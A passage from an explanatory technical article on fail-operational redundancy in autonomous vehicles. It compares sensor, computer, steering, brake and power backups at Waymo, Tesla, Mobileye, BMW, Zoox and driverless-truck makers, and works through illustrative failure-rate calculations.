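The monitor half of an A320 computer instead repeats the command calculation and compares the answers. That suits an elevator, which has one correct position at any moment, but there are many acceptable ways to drive around a parked van. Two good planning programs would often choose different paths, and a monitor that required them to match would keep rejecting safe ones, a problem that checking against limits avoids.

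But a path that would hit a pedestrian can pass the check if the software has not detected the pedestrian. Waymo calls the layer independent but does not disclose whether the layer has its own software for recognising objects. If it uses the main system's list of objects, both will miss any object that is not on the list. The 737 MAX had the same weakness, since extra computers would not have helped while they all read the same faulty vane.

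The collision-avoidance systems may cover that gap if they detect obstacles with their own sensors, or at least their own software. They are still a limited backup, because braking does not correct a wrong steering command, and braking for an object that isn't there can cause a rear-end crash.

Overheating or a collision could also disable both processors. Waymo cools its computer with the car's own liquid cooling system, and the coolant can reach 60°C in a Phoenix summer, according to ServeTheHome's *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). If both processors depend on one pump, its failure would eventually overheat both, though probably slowly enough for the car to stop first. A hard rear-end collision could damage both at once, since they sit in the boot.

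### How far cameras, lidar and radar can replace each other

Duplicate processors are of little use if the sensors give them nothing to work with. Waymo uses three types of sensor, and each is better at some tasks than the others:

| Task or condition | Cameras | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a traffic light | Yes | No | No |
| Distance to an object | Estimated from images | Measured precisely | Measured, with less detail |
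| Speed of another car | Estimated from successive images | Usually estimated from successive scans | Measured directly |
| Darkness | Need street lights or headlights | Works | Works |
| Heavy rain, fog or dust | Poor | Reduced | Usually the best of the three |

If a Waymo car loses its front cameras, lidar and radar can probably guide it to the side of the road, but they cannot detect whether the next traffic light is red. Waymo's detailed maps can show the light's position but not its colour. The car's perception is therefore fail-degraded, meaning that it can detect enough to stop but not enough to finish an ordinary city trip.

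Bad weather can also impair several sensors together. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car spends 1% of its time in fog. In clear weather, its cameras and its lidar each miss one obstacle in 10,000. In fog, the cameras miss one in ten and the lidar one in twenty. Averaged over all weather, the cameras miss about 0.11% of obstacles and the lidar about 0.06%. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same obstacle about 0.7 times in a million. But nearly all the misses happen in fog:

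0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00005

That is 50 in a million, about 75 times as many. Extra cameras would barely reduce this number, because the same fog would affect them too. A radar that missed one obstacle in 100 in any weather, independently of the other sensors, would cut it to 0.5 in a million. That radar would be a better backup than another camera, even though it would be the worst of the three sensors on average.

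ServeTheHome reports that one of Waymo's custom chips processes camera, lidar and radar data separately, then feeds all three into a single fusion model. The three sensor types therefore do not form three complete channels. Combining data early can improve detection, because a dim shape in a camera image and a few weak lidar returns may together be good evidence of a cyclist, even if neither is alone. But an error in the fusion model can make the car ignore an object that all three sensors detected. The chip checks for sensor errors before fusion, which can exclude corrupted data but cannot correct a mistake made later.

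### From 29 cameras to 13

The fifth-generation system on Waymo's Jaguars has 29 cameras and five lidars. The sixth generation has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Waymo says the smaller set keeps the redundancy that matters for safety, because the sensors' views still overlap and all three types cover the car's whole surroundings.

Better cameras explain much of the reduction. Waymo reports that each new camera has 17 megapixels, so the car needs fewer of them than it would at 5 or 8 megapixels. Thirteen of them produce 221 megapixels, about as many as 28 cameras with 8 megapixels each. Waymo also placed short-range lidars where they overlap with the cameras' views and can measure exact distances to nearby people or opening car doors.

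Pixel count indicates how much detail the cameras can capture, but not how redundant they are. If the cameras divided the view equally, losing one of 29 would remove about 3% of it, and losing one of 13 about 8%. The smaller set can still be redundant if another sensor covers each gap well enough for the car to stop. Ferreira and Fallahi's model of a hypothetical car somewhat supports this approach, since combining the work of several sensors saved more than simply removing them.

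Having fewer cameras also means fewer camera failures. If each camera failed once in 100,000 hours (an invented rate), a car with 29 cameras would have a failure about every 3,400 hours, and a car with 13 about every 7,700 hours. This is a benefit if the car has to stop or go in for repair after each failure. But Waymo has not published a map of what each sensor covers or a list of the failures the car can tolerate, so outsiders cannot check whether the smaller set is still redundant.

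Dirt and ice can cover many sensors at once, much as ice crystals blocked all three airspeed probes on Air France Flight 447. Waymo builds cleaning systems into its sensors to prevent this. The pumps, fluid and heaters in those systems therefore need backups, or at least a warning before they run out or fail.

### What Tesla duplicates

Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, opened to the public in Austin, Texas, in September 2026. *Tesla Cybercab Roundup* (Alvarez, 2026) lists eight exterior cameras: two on the windscreen, one on the front bumper, one on each front wing, one in each door pillar and one at the rear. The only radar is inside the cabin, where it helps control the airbags.

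The cameras back each other up to some extent. If one windscreen camera fails, the other and the bumper camera still cover the road ahead. Mud on the bumper will probably not reach the windscreen. But the two windscreen cameras share a pane of glass and depend on the same ventilation. Alvarez reports that the ventilation may keep running when it appears to be off, partly to keep the cameras' view clear. If it fails on a humid day, both cameras could fog up. Low sun could dazzle all three forward cameras at once.

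Tesla handles bad weather partly by restricting when its cars drive. Its *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025), which covers the Model Y cars in the same service, allows driving in light and moderate rain, fog and snow, but not in heavy rain, flooding, or on snowy or icy roads. A car that meets unexpected extreme weather should pull over at the nearest safe place. This resembles an ETOPS limit, but the car needs a usable camera view to reach that place. At 100 km/h, even hard braking takes about 4.5 seconds and 64 metres, so a car that suddenly loses its forward view has to cover that distance using what it detected earlier.

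Tesla's driving computer, called AI4 or Hardware 4, has two processors on one board. Tesla says both run the same tasks and check each other's results in real time, and that either can take over if the other has an error, according to TeslaMagz's *Tesla AI4 brings two parallel brains to self-driving and Optimus*. BASENOR's *Tesla AI4 Chip Explained* reports that Tesla published this on X on 20 February 2026.

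Tesla's computer compares the outputs of two processors. As with Waymo's, a disagreement does not show which processor is wrong. Both processors are also on one board, so the same leak or crack could damage both. SemiAnalysis' *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion* reports that the entertainment system's processor is on that board as well.

The low-voltage supply that runs the electronics has a backup. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) warns rescuers that cutting the 48-volt battery's cables may not switch off the low-voltage system "due to system redundancies", so they must also cut a loop of wire that disconnects the high-voltage battery. The high-voltage battery can presumably power the electronics through a converter if the 48-volt battery fails. Tesla does not describe how the two batteries are wired to the two processors. If both processors depend on the same fuse or connector,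 a second battery will not protect them when that part fails.

In a February 2026 filing with a California regulator, Tesla also presented remote operators as a form of redundancy, according to a report quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026). They can help when the driving software cannot handle a situation, but only while the car has a connection and a working computer, so they add little protection against the failure of both processors.

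### Whether Tesla needs both processors to drive

If one of Tesla's AI4 processors can run all the driving software, the other is a full backup. If the software needs both, losing either would leave, at best, a reduced program that could stop the car.

Tesla's previous computer, Hardware 3, also had two processors, but people who studied the software reported that it had outgrown one and was using some of the other's capacity, leaving no full backup. In April 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, confirmed that Hardware 3 could not support unsupervised driving, according to Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* (2026).

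Tesla's February statement implies that AI4 does not have this problem, because each processor runs the same tasks. But the software's neural network has since grown from about 1 billion parameters to about 10 billion in version 15, which Tesla released to US customers in November, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克称特斯拉FSD v15实景视图仅动用AI4芯片一个TRIP加速器一半算力* (2026), a Chinese news report. The robotaxis run the same software.

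Musk puts AI4's memory at 16 gigabytes per processor. Tesla has not published how much memory each parameter takes, but two common formats give different answers:

- **One byte per parameter:** The network takes 10 gigabytes. It fits on one processor, with 6 gigabytes left for everything else.
- **Two bytes per parameter:** The network takes 20 gigabytes. It does not fit on one processor, so Tesla would have to split it between the two.

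Companies often use one byte or less per parameter in hardware like this, so a full copy of the network on each processor is plausible. Memory bandwidth may be a tighter limit than capacity. Electrek reports that AI4's bandwidth is about 384 gigabytes per second. Reading 10 gigabytes at that rate takes 26 milliseconds, so the network could run at most 38 times a second. That is fast enough for driving, but the calculation assumes that each processor has the full bandwidth to itself. If the two share it and both run the whole network, the limit falls to 19 times a second.

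AI4 also seems to have spare capacity. Musk said that the new on-screen view of the road, which the car generates with AI, uses only half of one of AI4's accelerators. In November he wrote that cars will stay on AI4 because it is "enough to solve superhuman driving" (Faisal, 2026, *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car*). Electrek asked why Tesla then plans a version with twice the memory. Musk explained that the current type of memory is getting old, which is reasonable, but Tesla made similar promises about Hardware 3.

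It is unclear whether some Teslas have a third processor. In January, Electrek's *Tesla quietly starts shipping Model Y with new AI4.5 computer* (2026) described a firmware analysis that pointed to three processors in some new cars. A third processor could break ties between the other two or just add computing power. In December, The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reported that Musk had scrapped a planned chip also called AI4.5. Both reports may be right if the name referred to two products. Alvarez describes the Cybercab's computer as similar to Hardware 4, with changes that Tesla has not disclosed.

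Tesla's robotaxis probably carry a full second copy of the driving software, because Tesla has described the design that way and the memory figures allow it. But Tesla has not confirmed that it kept this design after the network grew tenfold, and a manufacturer short of computing power would be tempted to use the backup.

### The dispute over lidar

According to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, developers of automated vehicles agreed for nearly two decades that cameras, lidar and radar had to compensate for each other's weaknesses. Tesla broke with that view in 2016. Musk has argued that extra types of sensor can make a car less safe because the car cannot tell which are right when they disagree with the cameras.

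He is partly right, and it depends on how the car combines the sensors. Suppose that cameras miss one obstacle in 1,000 and cause one false braking every 10,000 km, and that radar does the same independently (invented figures again):

| Rule | Obstacles missed | False braking |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 10,000 km |
| Brake if either detects an obstacle | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 per 10,000 km |
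| Brake only if both detect one | 2 in 1,000 | Almost none |

If the car brakes only when both radar and cameras detect an obstacle, it misses twice as many obstacles as it would with cameras alone. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, it misses far fewer but brakes unnecessarily twice as often. Real systems instead weigh the evidence from both, and can weight each sensor according to the conditions. For example, radar usually measures another car's speed better in fog, while only a camera can identify a red light.

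Removing a sensor also removes a way to detect errors, since comparing its readings with those of other sensors can reveal them. The revised MCAS flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX switches off when the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. A driverless car cannot switch off its perception system, but it can slow down when its sensors disagree.

Tesla's history gives little support to Musk's case. Electrek's *Tesla rolls first steering wheel-less Cybercab unit off the line* (2026) reports that the company removed radar from new Model 3 and Model Y cars in 2021 against its engineers' advice, and that crashes, near misses and false braking then increased. If radar had mainly caused confusion, false braking should have fallen. But Tesla was also rewriting its software at the time, so the increase does not show that cars with radar are inherently safer.

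A better argument for cameras is that people drive by sight and roads are built for it. If most crashes happen because the software misjudges what it has already detected, better software will prevent more of them than a second type of sensor. Tesla can also collect training data from millions of customers' cars, which have the same kind of cameras. But glare and fog also impair human drivers, and Lala's target for driverless cars was the safety record of airliners, not of human drivers. The cost argument against lidar has also weakened, since Waymo reports that prices have fallen sharply over the past five years.

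Waymo concludes from its 200 million miles that cameras alone are not enough for safe driving at scale. Its mileage is good evidence that cameras, lidar and radar work together, but weaker evidence that the car needs all three, because Waymo has not published how the same car performs with its lidar switched off. The main argument for lidar is therefore that glare, fog and darkness can affect every camera on a car, so adding more cameras would not make their failures independent.

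### Mobileye's two separate systems

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance systems to many carmakers, has a third approach, which it calls "True Redundancy". RobotDyn's *Tesla's AI4 Chip* summarises it as combining camera data with radar and lidar, but Mobileye's design combines them much later than Waymo's fusion model does. One subsystem builds a complete picture of the surroundings from cameras alone, and another builds its own from radar and lidar. The car combines the pictures only afterwards, so an error in one subsystem's recognition software does not affect the other's.

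Mobileye also argues that separate subsystems are much easier to test. Suppose the goal is at most one dangerous perception failure in 100 million hours. To demonstrate that with 95% confidence, a single system would have to drive about 300 million hours without one. If there are two independent subsystems, each needs to fail no more than once in 10,000 hours:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ per hour

About 30,000 hours without a failure would be enough for each, which a modest test fleet can drive in a year. (The calculation treats a joint failure as two failures within the same hour.)

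This reduction in testing time holds only if the two subsystems fail independently. If 1% of failures affect both, the joint rate is about 10⁻⁶ per hour, a hundred times too high, and testing each subsystem separately would not reveal the problem. Both may fail because the same engineers misunderstood a traffic situation, or because an unusual object is hard for both to recognise. To find these failures, Mobileye has to run the subsystems side by side and count how often they fail together, which again takes a very large number of hours.

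The second subsystem is also not a complete channel, because radar and lidar cannot detect the color of a traffic light. The cameras therefore have no full backup for that task, just as in a Waymo car. Mobileye's separation is most valuable for detecting obstacles, which each subsystem can do alone. However, the company loses some of the benefit of combining weak signals early, and probably needs more computing power to build two pictures of the surroundings instead of one.

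### Evidence that the backups work

Waymo and Tesla both publish their robotaxi mileage. On Tesla's July 2026 earnings call, its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles and "zero notable incidents", according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026). The total had passed 1 million miles by early September. Earlier, in February, TechRadar's *Tesla hails the arrival of its first Cybercab* reported that Tesla's robotaxis had crashed about once every 57,000 miles, four times as often as Tesla's own estimate for human drivers.

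Mileage and crash rates are weak evidence of how well a car's backups work, because a car can drive a million miles without needing its second processor, or crash with every part working. For instance, when a Tesla robotaxi drove through a row of bollards, TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* suggested that its mapping was at fault, not its sensors.

The useful figures would be how often a processor or sensor failed and how often the backup then took over properly. If each of two processors failed once in 10,000 hours and robotaxis averaged 25 mph, Tesla's million miles would represent 40,000 hours and about eight processor failures. Even if the backup had worked all eight times, its true failure rate could be as high as 31%, with 95% confidence. On the same assumptions, Waymo's 200 million miles would represent 8 million hours and about 1,600 failures. If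 the backup had worked every time, its true failure rate would be below about 0.2%, with the same confidence.

Waymo may therefore already have good evidence about its processors, but it has not published how many faults occurred or how the switch-overs went. For ETOPS approval, by comparison, the FAA checks the fleet's record of in-flight shutdowns and normally asks for far less experience than Waymo has in total.

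Engineers can test backup systems without waiting for parts to fail. On a test track, they can cut the power to one processor, cover a lens or send false data to the fusion software, and repeat this thousands of times at different speeds. Neither Waymo nor Tesla has published a full set of results from such tests. Those results would be strong evidence of how the cars handle the faults that engineers chose to create, but tests can miss hazards that nobody thought to include, such as the ice that cut the thrust of both engines on the 777 at Heathrow.

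## Duplicated steering and brakes in cars and trucks

A backup computer is useful only if it can still steer and brake the vehicle. In an ordinary car, the driver can do both by muscle power when the electronics fail. The steering wheel turns a column, which slides a toothed bar called the rack from side to side to turn the front wheels. The brake pedal pushes fluid through pipes to the brakes at each wheel. If the powered assistance fails, the steering becomes heavy and the pedal hard, but the driver can still get the car to the side of the road.

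Klomp, Jonasson and colleagues (2019), in *Trends in vehicle motion control for automated driving on public roads*, explain that when a steering assistance motor fails in a car with a human driver, it only has to go slack so that it does not resist the driver. In a driverless car, a slack motor leaves nothing to steer the wheels. They describe a test in which a car lost its steering force at 70 km/h in a bend with a radius of 50 metres. The forces on the tyres straightened the wheels within about 0.8 seconds, and the car quickly left its lane. The engineers chose this case to make the effect obvious, and no robotaxi should take a bend that fast. But even in a gentler bend, a backup that took several seconds to start would probably be too late.

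### A steering motor with two halves

A driverless car therefore needs a second powered way to move the steering rack. Klomp and colleagues list several layouts, including two separate motors and one motor with two independent sets of windings. Each layout has two power stages, which are the electronics that feed current to the motor. Each power stage needs its own controller, power supply and data connection. The car also needs several sensors to measure which way the wheels point.

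What remains after a failure depends on the part:

| What fails | What remains |
|---|---|
| One set of windings, power stage or controller | About half the steering force |
| One power supply or data connection | About half the steering force, if the other half has its own |
| One of three position sensors | Full steering, because the other two outvote it |
| One of two position sensors | A disagreement that the car must settle with other evidence, such as wheel speeds |
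| A motor or the rack jams | Probably no steering, however many motors there are |

Half the steering force is usually enough on the road. Turning the tyres takes the most force when the car is stationary, so a motor strong enough for parking has much more force than it needs at speed. A car that has lost half its steering force might struggle to turn its wheels at a kerb but could still follow a motorway bend.

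Two motors protect against more faults than one motor with two sets of windings, because the windings share a shaft and bearings. Both layouts still push on a single steering rack. Ordinary cars have always had this single point of failure, and carmakers deal with it by making the rack strong.

The two halves are normally identical, so they may share a defect. If 1% of failures disable both, each half can fail no more than once in a million hours to meet the car industry's target of one failure in 100 million hours:

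0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸ per hour

That is a demanding figure for a motor, its electronics and its power supply together.

### Two power supplies

Automated driving continuously draws more than 2 kilowatts, according to Klomp and colleagues, and an ordinary 12-volt battery can go flat within 20 minutes if its charging source fails. That is ample time for a car that stops within a minute, but it leaves little margin for the fifteen-minute drive through a tunnel in the earlier example, particularly if the battery is old or cold.

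A second supply also helps if a short circuit pulls down the voltage for everything on the same wiring. A partial short may not carry enough current to melt a fuse, so Klomp and colleagues recommend electronic fuses, which can react faster, and two separate supply paths. A link between the paths lets either one charge the other's battery but, like Zoox's cross-connection, it needs a switch that opens quickly. In 2019, Klomp and colleagues judged that even a design with two batteries and two converters did not fully meet the target, because those parts failed too often.

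### Replacing the driver's foot

Every car already has four brakes. Carmakers also split the hydraulic pipes into two circuits, often with one front wheel and the opposite rear wheel on each, so that a leak leaves half the brakes working. A driverless car keeps these advantages but has no foot to push the fluid. A typical design has three ways to replace it:

1. The main brake unit uses an electric motor to push a piston, which sends pressure to all four wheels.
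2. If the main unit fails, a second unit with its own controller and power supply builds the pressure. This can be the pump that the car already has for stability control, although it may work more slowly.
3. If both units fail, the electric parking brake squeezes the rear brakes with small motors and needs no fluid.

The parking brake is a poor substitute for the other two. Klomp and colleagues assume that an automated car normally brakes at no more than 5 m/s², which stops it from 100 km/h in 77 metres. If the parking brake slowed the car at 2 m/s² (an illustrative figure), stopping would take 193 metres and 14 seconds. Braking also shifts weight off the rear wheels, so the parking brake can lock them and make the car spin.

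The parking brake protects against some faults that the two pressure units share. Both units push the same fluid through the same pipes, so fluid that has boiled on a long descent weakens both. The parking brake uses motors instead of fluid, but it may use the same rear pads, and it adds little protection if its motors depend on the main unit's controller.

Brake-by-wire designs can replace hydraulic fluid with an electric motor at each wheel. If one motor fails, the other three brakes still work, but the uneven force pulls the car to one side. The car can correct this by steering against the pull or easing off the opposite brake.

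Four brake motors on one power supply can all fail together, so designers can power each diagonal pair of wheels from a separate supply. Losing one supply then halves the maximum braking. On a dry road a car can brake at nearly 10 m/s², so the remaining pair could provide about 5 m/s². That is enough for an ordinary stop, but the car can no longer brake at full strength in an emergency.

### Steering with the brakes

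Brakes can also serve as backup steering. Braking only the left wheels slows that side of the car and turns it left. Jonasson and Thor (2018) modelled this in *Steering Redundancy for Self-Driving Vehicles using Differential Braking* and checked their models against a test car.

Asymmetric braking is attractive as a backup for steering because it provides dissimilar redundancy using equipment already on the vehicle. *Analysis of Potential in Asymmetric Braking for Autonomous Applications*, a thesis on heavy vehicles, considers it because a second steering actuator would add significant cost and bulk. Sung, Choi and Huh (2024), in *A Differential Brake-Actuated Steering System for Redundancy of Steer-by-Wire*, propose a similar backup for cars with no steering column.

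Brakes cannot turn a car as sharply as its steering can, and their effect varies with road grip and suspension design. In the tests that Klomp and colleagues describe, the car followed a different curve depending on whether the driver held the steering wheel. When the driver let go, the force on the braked front wheel turned the steering after about a second. Jonasson and Thor designed a controller to compensate for such movements.

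The best suspension for this method has a large positive scrub radius, so each front wheel pivots around a point well inboard of the tyre's centre. Carmakers often choose a small or negative scrub radius instead, because it helps keep the car straight when one brake fails. A suspension that suits the steering backup can therefore make a brake fault harder to handle.

Steering by braking also slows the vehicle and heats the brakes. This hardly matters during a stop, but it makes the method unsuitable for driving several kilometres to the next exit. The failed steering motor must also turn freely, because a jammed rack would hold the wheels at the wrong angle. The backup is also lost if a single electrical fault disables both the steering and the brakes.

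Cars with separately driven wheels could instead steer by varying the drive force on each side, which need not slow them down. *Control Allocation Approach Using Differential Steering to Compensate for Steering Actuator Failure* reports experiments with a demonstrator vehicle that stayed under control after a steering actuator suddenly failed. Most cars do not have a motor for each wheel. NASA has studied a similar emergency method for aircraft, using engine thrust in place of the control surfaces.

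### Working together or in turn

Two actuators can share the work all the time, or one can wait until the other fails. Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*, describe a BMW design of the second kind, then being road-tested. It has two channels, each with its own sensors, computing, steering and brakes. The backup channel stays ready while the main one drives. After a failure, the switching logic has 200 milliseconds to activate a working channel. The car must then slow down and ask the driver to take over, and if nobody responds, it carries out an emergency manoeuvre such as braking.

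If a fault points a car two degrees off its lane at 100 km/h, the car moves about 20 centimetres sideways in 200 milliseconds, which is usually tolerable.

BMW's backup computer can also control the main steering and brake actuators if they still work, which is useful because they can do more than the backup actuators. This flexibility complicates the switching logic. Schmid and colleagues checked the logic with software that explores the possible sequences of events, and found failures that they think other methods would have missed.

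The design has only one drive unit, and the hazard grades in ISO 26262 help explain why. The standard grades each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises, and how easily someone could avoid the harm. The grades run from A to D, with D the strictest, and a category below A covers hazards that ordinary quality control can handle. In examples that Klomp and colleagues reproduce, losing the steering on a highway and losing the brakes in a city are both graded D, while losing drive power on a highway, or even on a level crossing, falls below A.

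Those ratings assume that a driver can respond to the loss of power. If nobody could, the same table would rate a loss of power A at the level crossing and B on the highway. An ADS can still coast the car to the shoulder, so the true ratings may be lower, but a carmaker should not reuse the ratings for a car with a driver in a driverless one.

Airliners use both arrangements:

| | Boeing 777 | Airbus A320 | Car with duplicated steering |
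|---|---|---|---|
| Actuators | Two on each elevator and aileron, three on the rudder | Two on each elevator | Two motors, or two sets of windings, on one rack |
| How they work | Together | One moves the elevator while the other damps it | Together or in turn |
| Power | Three hydraulic systems | Three hydraulic systems | Two electrical supplies, often fed by one high-voltage battery |
| If both actuators fail | The other elevator or aileron still works | The other elevator still works | Braking on one side may steer the car |

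A car's two front wheels share a steering rack, whereas an airliner has an elevator on each side of the tail. The car's power supplies are also usually less separate than the airliner's. Both of the car's supplies may lose their charging source at once and have to rely on small batteries, though only for minutes.

Actuators that work together have the advantage that each journey tests both, whereas an idle backup needs regular tests of its own. But if one of two motors on the same steering rack receives a wrong command, the motors can push against each other until the car switches off the faulty one.

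### Steer-by-wire in production cars

Steer-by-wire removes the mechanical link between the steering wheel and the front wheels, so even a car with a human driver needs powered backups. Infiniti's Q50, launched in 2013, was an early example, but it kept the steering column. A clutch separated the column's two ends in normal driving and joined them if the electronics failed. This mechanical backup protects against faults that all the electronics share, including a complete loss of power. But a clutch that stays open for years is a likely place for a latent fault unless the car tests it, and the column still takes up space.

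Tesla's Cybertruck and the Chinese-made Nio ET9 have no mechanical backup for steering. The ET9 became the first steer-by-wire car cleared for sale in China in November 2024, according to ChinaEVHome's *China Issues Steer-by-Wire Standard with NIO Leading Implementation* (2025). By March 2026, four more Chinese models were due to adopt the technology, according to Internet Info Agency's *Steer-by-Wire Gains Traction as NIO ET9 Leads New Models* (2026).

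China now has detailed rules for these cars in GB 17675-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Steering system of motor vehicles* (2025), which took effect on 1 July 2026. Global China EV reports that earlier versions required a mechanical fallback, although the ET9's approval suggests there was already some way around this. According to All About Industries, manufacturers may still fit a mechanical backup. Companies including Nio, BYD, Toyota and Mercedes-Benz helped draft the standard.

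The standard sets out responses to a loss of power, a failure of the steering control signals, and a failure to deliver force to the wheels, according to Gasgoo's *Mandatory National Standard for Automotive Steering Released, Effective July 1*. When the steering motors and their control signals share a power supply, one permitted approach is for the car to continue on stored energy after that supply fails. It must slow to 10 km/h or stop while the battery still holds a set reserve, similar to an airliner's fuel reserve. If the fault has also weakened the brakes below their normal requirement, the car must stop completely.

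The reserve has to be large enough for 18 lane changes in 90 seconds at about 20 km/h, each moving the car at least 3 metres sideways. That is far more steering than most drivers would need to pull over. Buses and heavier trucks need enough for nine lane changes.

The standard also limits how soon and how sharply a car may slow automatically after a fault. The car must wait at least 60 seconds after detecting the fault and then decelerate at no more than 2 m/s², although systems such as automatic emergency braking may act sooner and brake harder. A car travelling at 100 km/h would cover about 1.7 kilometres before it began to slow, then take another 14 seconds to stop. The delay presumably gives the driver time to choose a safe place and avoids surprising the traffic behind. BMW's design has to start slowing as soon as the backup takes over, which shortens the exposure time but gives other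 drivers less notice.

The car also has to monitor its backup battery. A yellow warning appears if the battery has aged or run down too far to complete the full test, and a red one appears if its remaining charge is too low to complete half the test. In a driverless car, these warnings would have to go to the ADS, which would need a rule for when to stop.

The Chinese standard does not set such a rule. It excludes vehicles with "autonomous steering systems", in which a driver need not have primary control, and its limits on steering effort are based on someone holding the wheel. ISO's guideline *Road vehicles — Steer-by-wire systems* (May 2026) also covers only manual driving and describes its requirements as necessary but not sufficient. Makers of driverless cars can start from both documents, but neither establishes how much redundancy is enough when nobody is driving.

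### Driverless trucks

A loaded truck is harder to stop than a car and easier to tip over. Klomp and colleagues assume normal automated braking of up to 3.5 m/s² for a truck, so it needs 110 metres to stop from 100 km/h, compared with 77 for a car. Some articulated trucks start to roll over at a sideways acceleration of only 3.5 m/s², and the trailer's sideways acceleration can be 1.1 to 1.3 times the cab's. A sudden steering correction that produces 3 m/s² at the cab could therefore produce 3.9 m/s² at the trailer, which might tip it over, so the backup steering has to take control smoothly as well as quickly.

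Trucks with air brakes already have a fail-safe. Compressed air holds their parking brakes off, and springs apply them if the air leaks out. This stops the truck without electricity or a driver, but not necessarily in a safe place. Sudden unwanted braking on a highway is graded D in the ISO 26262 examples, the same as losing the brakes in a city.

Klomp and colleagues also report a test of steering by braking on a three-axle truck. The truck made a double lane change at 60 km/h and followed the intended path reasonably well. The method may therefore be good enough to reach a hard shoulder, but possibly not for a long drive to the next exit, because the brakes could overheat.

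Truck makers are therefore duplicating the systems themselves. Volvo Autonomous Solutions lists redundant steering, braking, communication, computing and power management on its VNL Autonomous, a long-distance truck designed to drive itself. Torc, the self-driving company owned by Daimler Truck, similarly aims for Daimler's trucks to handle failures in braking, steering, power distribution and messaging between components. Aurora, which supplies the self-driving system for Volvo's truck, says the second brake system must bring the truck to a safe stop if the main one fails.

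These descriptions cover the right functions, but they do not show how independent the duplicates are. Two brake controllers may still share an air tank or a connector. The descriptions also do not show whether a truck could reach the next exit on its backups, which matters more for a truck than for a city robotaxi because a truck may not fit on a narrow shoulder.

### PACCAR and the observer in the driver's seat

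In spring 2025, Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks, PACCAR, which made the Peterbilt trucks Aurora was using, asked for a person in that seat. In *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (2025), Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, attributed the request to "certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform". Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) noted that he did not elaborate. The parts may have belonged to the steering or brakes, but neither company has identified them.

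Urmson disagreed that the truck needed anyone. He cited 2.7 million tests covering nearly 10,000 requirements, and more than 6,000 miles without a driver. Aurora nevertheless moved its observer from the back seat to the front, with instructions not to operate the truck.

Those tests are substantial evidence about the whole system, but 6,000 miles is only about 100 hours of highway driving, which is far too little to measure how often a new part fails. PACCAR also knew more about its own prototype parts. Its caution was reasonable if it lacked failure data, although an observer who never touches the controls would add little protection. The request makes more sense if PACCAR expected the observer to step in during an emergency, whatever their official role.

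On 28 July 2026 PACCAR's chief executive, Preston Feight, said the company still had "no plans to take the driver out at this point in time" (Transport Topics, *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now*, 2026). The exception is a group of Peterbilts that use technology from another company, Kodiak, and run without people on private oilfield roads in Texas and New Mexico. These roads presumably have less traffic, so a truck that stops after a fault is less likely to endanger anyone else.

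Aurora avoided the problem by buying trucks from another manufacturer. Its second-generation vehicles are International LT tractors, which need no observer, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* reports that the engineering company Roush installs the self-driving equipment and redundant systems after Aurora buys the trucks. Aurora had completed nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June. Many of those were probably in Peterbilts with an observer in the driver's seat, since the International trucks had only recently entered service.

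In late July, Aurora had 25 trucks operating, only "a handful" of them Internationals, and expected a couple of hundred by the end of the year, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Volvo's factory-built trucks were already carrying freight between Dallas and Houston, but Volvo did not plan to start driverless runs until the first quarter of 2027. Aurora's first trucks to return to the highway without an observer were therefore conversions, not the factory-built trucks designed around duplicate systems. PACCAR and Aurora are still developing a truck that PACCAR can build on its own assembly lines, using Aurora hardware due to enter production in the second half of 2027.

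## Zoox: removing manual controls and the weight that goes with them

Zoox built its robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, which Aurora's trucks still have although their driving system does not use them. The robotaxi is a short electric car with two pairs of seats that face each other. Its two ends are alike and it can drive in either direction, so it can leave a parking space without turning around. Its lamps switch between white and red to show other drivers which end is the front.

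A car without equipment for a driver may not weigh less than an ordinary one, because it carries duplicate steering, brakes and power supplies and still needs to protect its passengers in a crash.

### Steering from both ends

Most cars with duplicated steering have two motors on one rack, so if the rack jams, neither motor can steer the car. Zoox's vehicle steers all four wheels, with a separate steering system at each end, and the company says the vehicle can drive safely with either system if the other fails.

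This arrangement may even cope with a jam. If the front wheels stick at five degrees to the left, the car can travel in a straight line by turning its rear wheels five degrees left too, with its body at a slight angle to the road. It can then follow a bend by turning the rear wheels slightly more or less. Zoox does not specify whether its backup covers a jam, and wheels stuck at a sharp angle would probably force the car to stop. Steering from the rear alone is also harder at speed, because the tail swings outwards before the car turns. After stopping, a Zoox could in principle drive off in the other direction, with the working steering in front.

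The brakes have two electronic control units, each able to work alone, and the parking brake has a separate control system. Two other computers, the Executive Motion Unit and the Backup Motion Unit, coordinate steering and speed. They have separate power supplies and check each other for faults. Zoox says both are very unlikely to fail undetected, so each presumably also checks itself, as the paired computers on the DC-10 did.

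The car can also use its symmetry when a sensor gets dirty or breaks. If cleaning the sensor doesn't help, the car can limit itself to the direction of travel in which the loss matters least. It can also slow down or stop. The car is then fail-degraded, and it needs no extra sensor for this.

### From self-certification to an exemption

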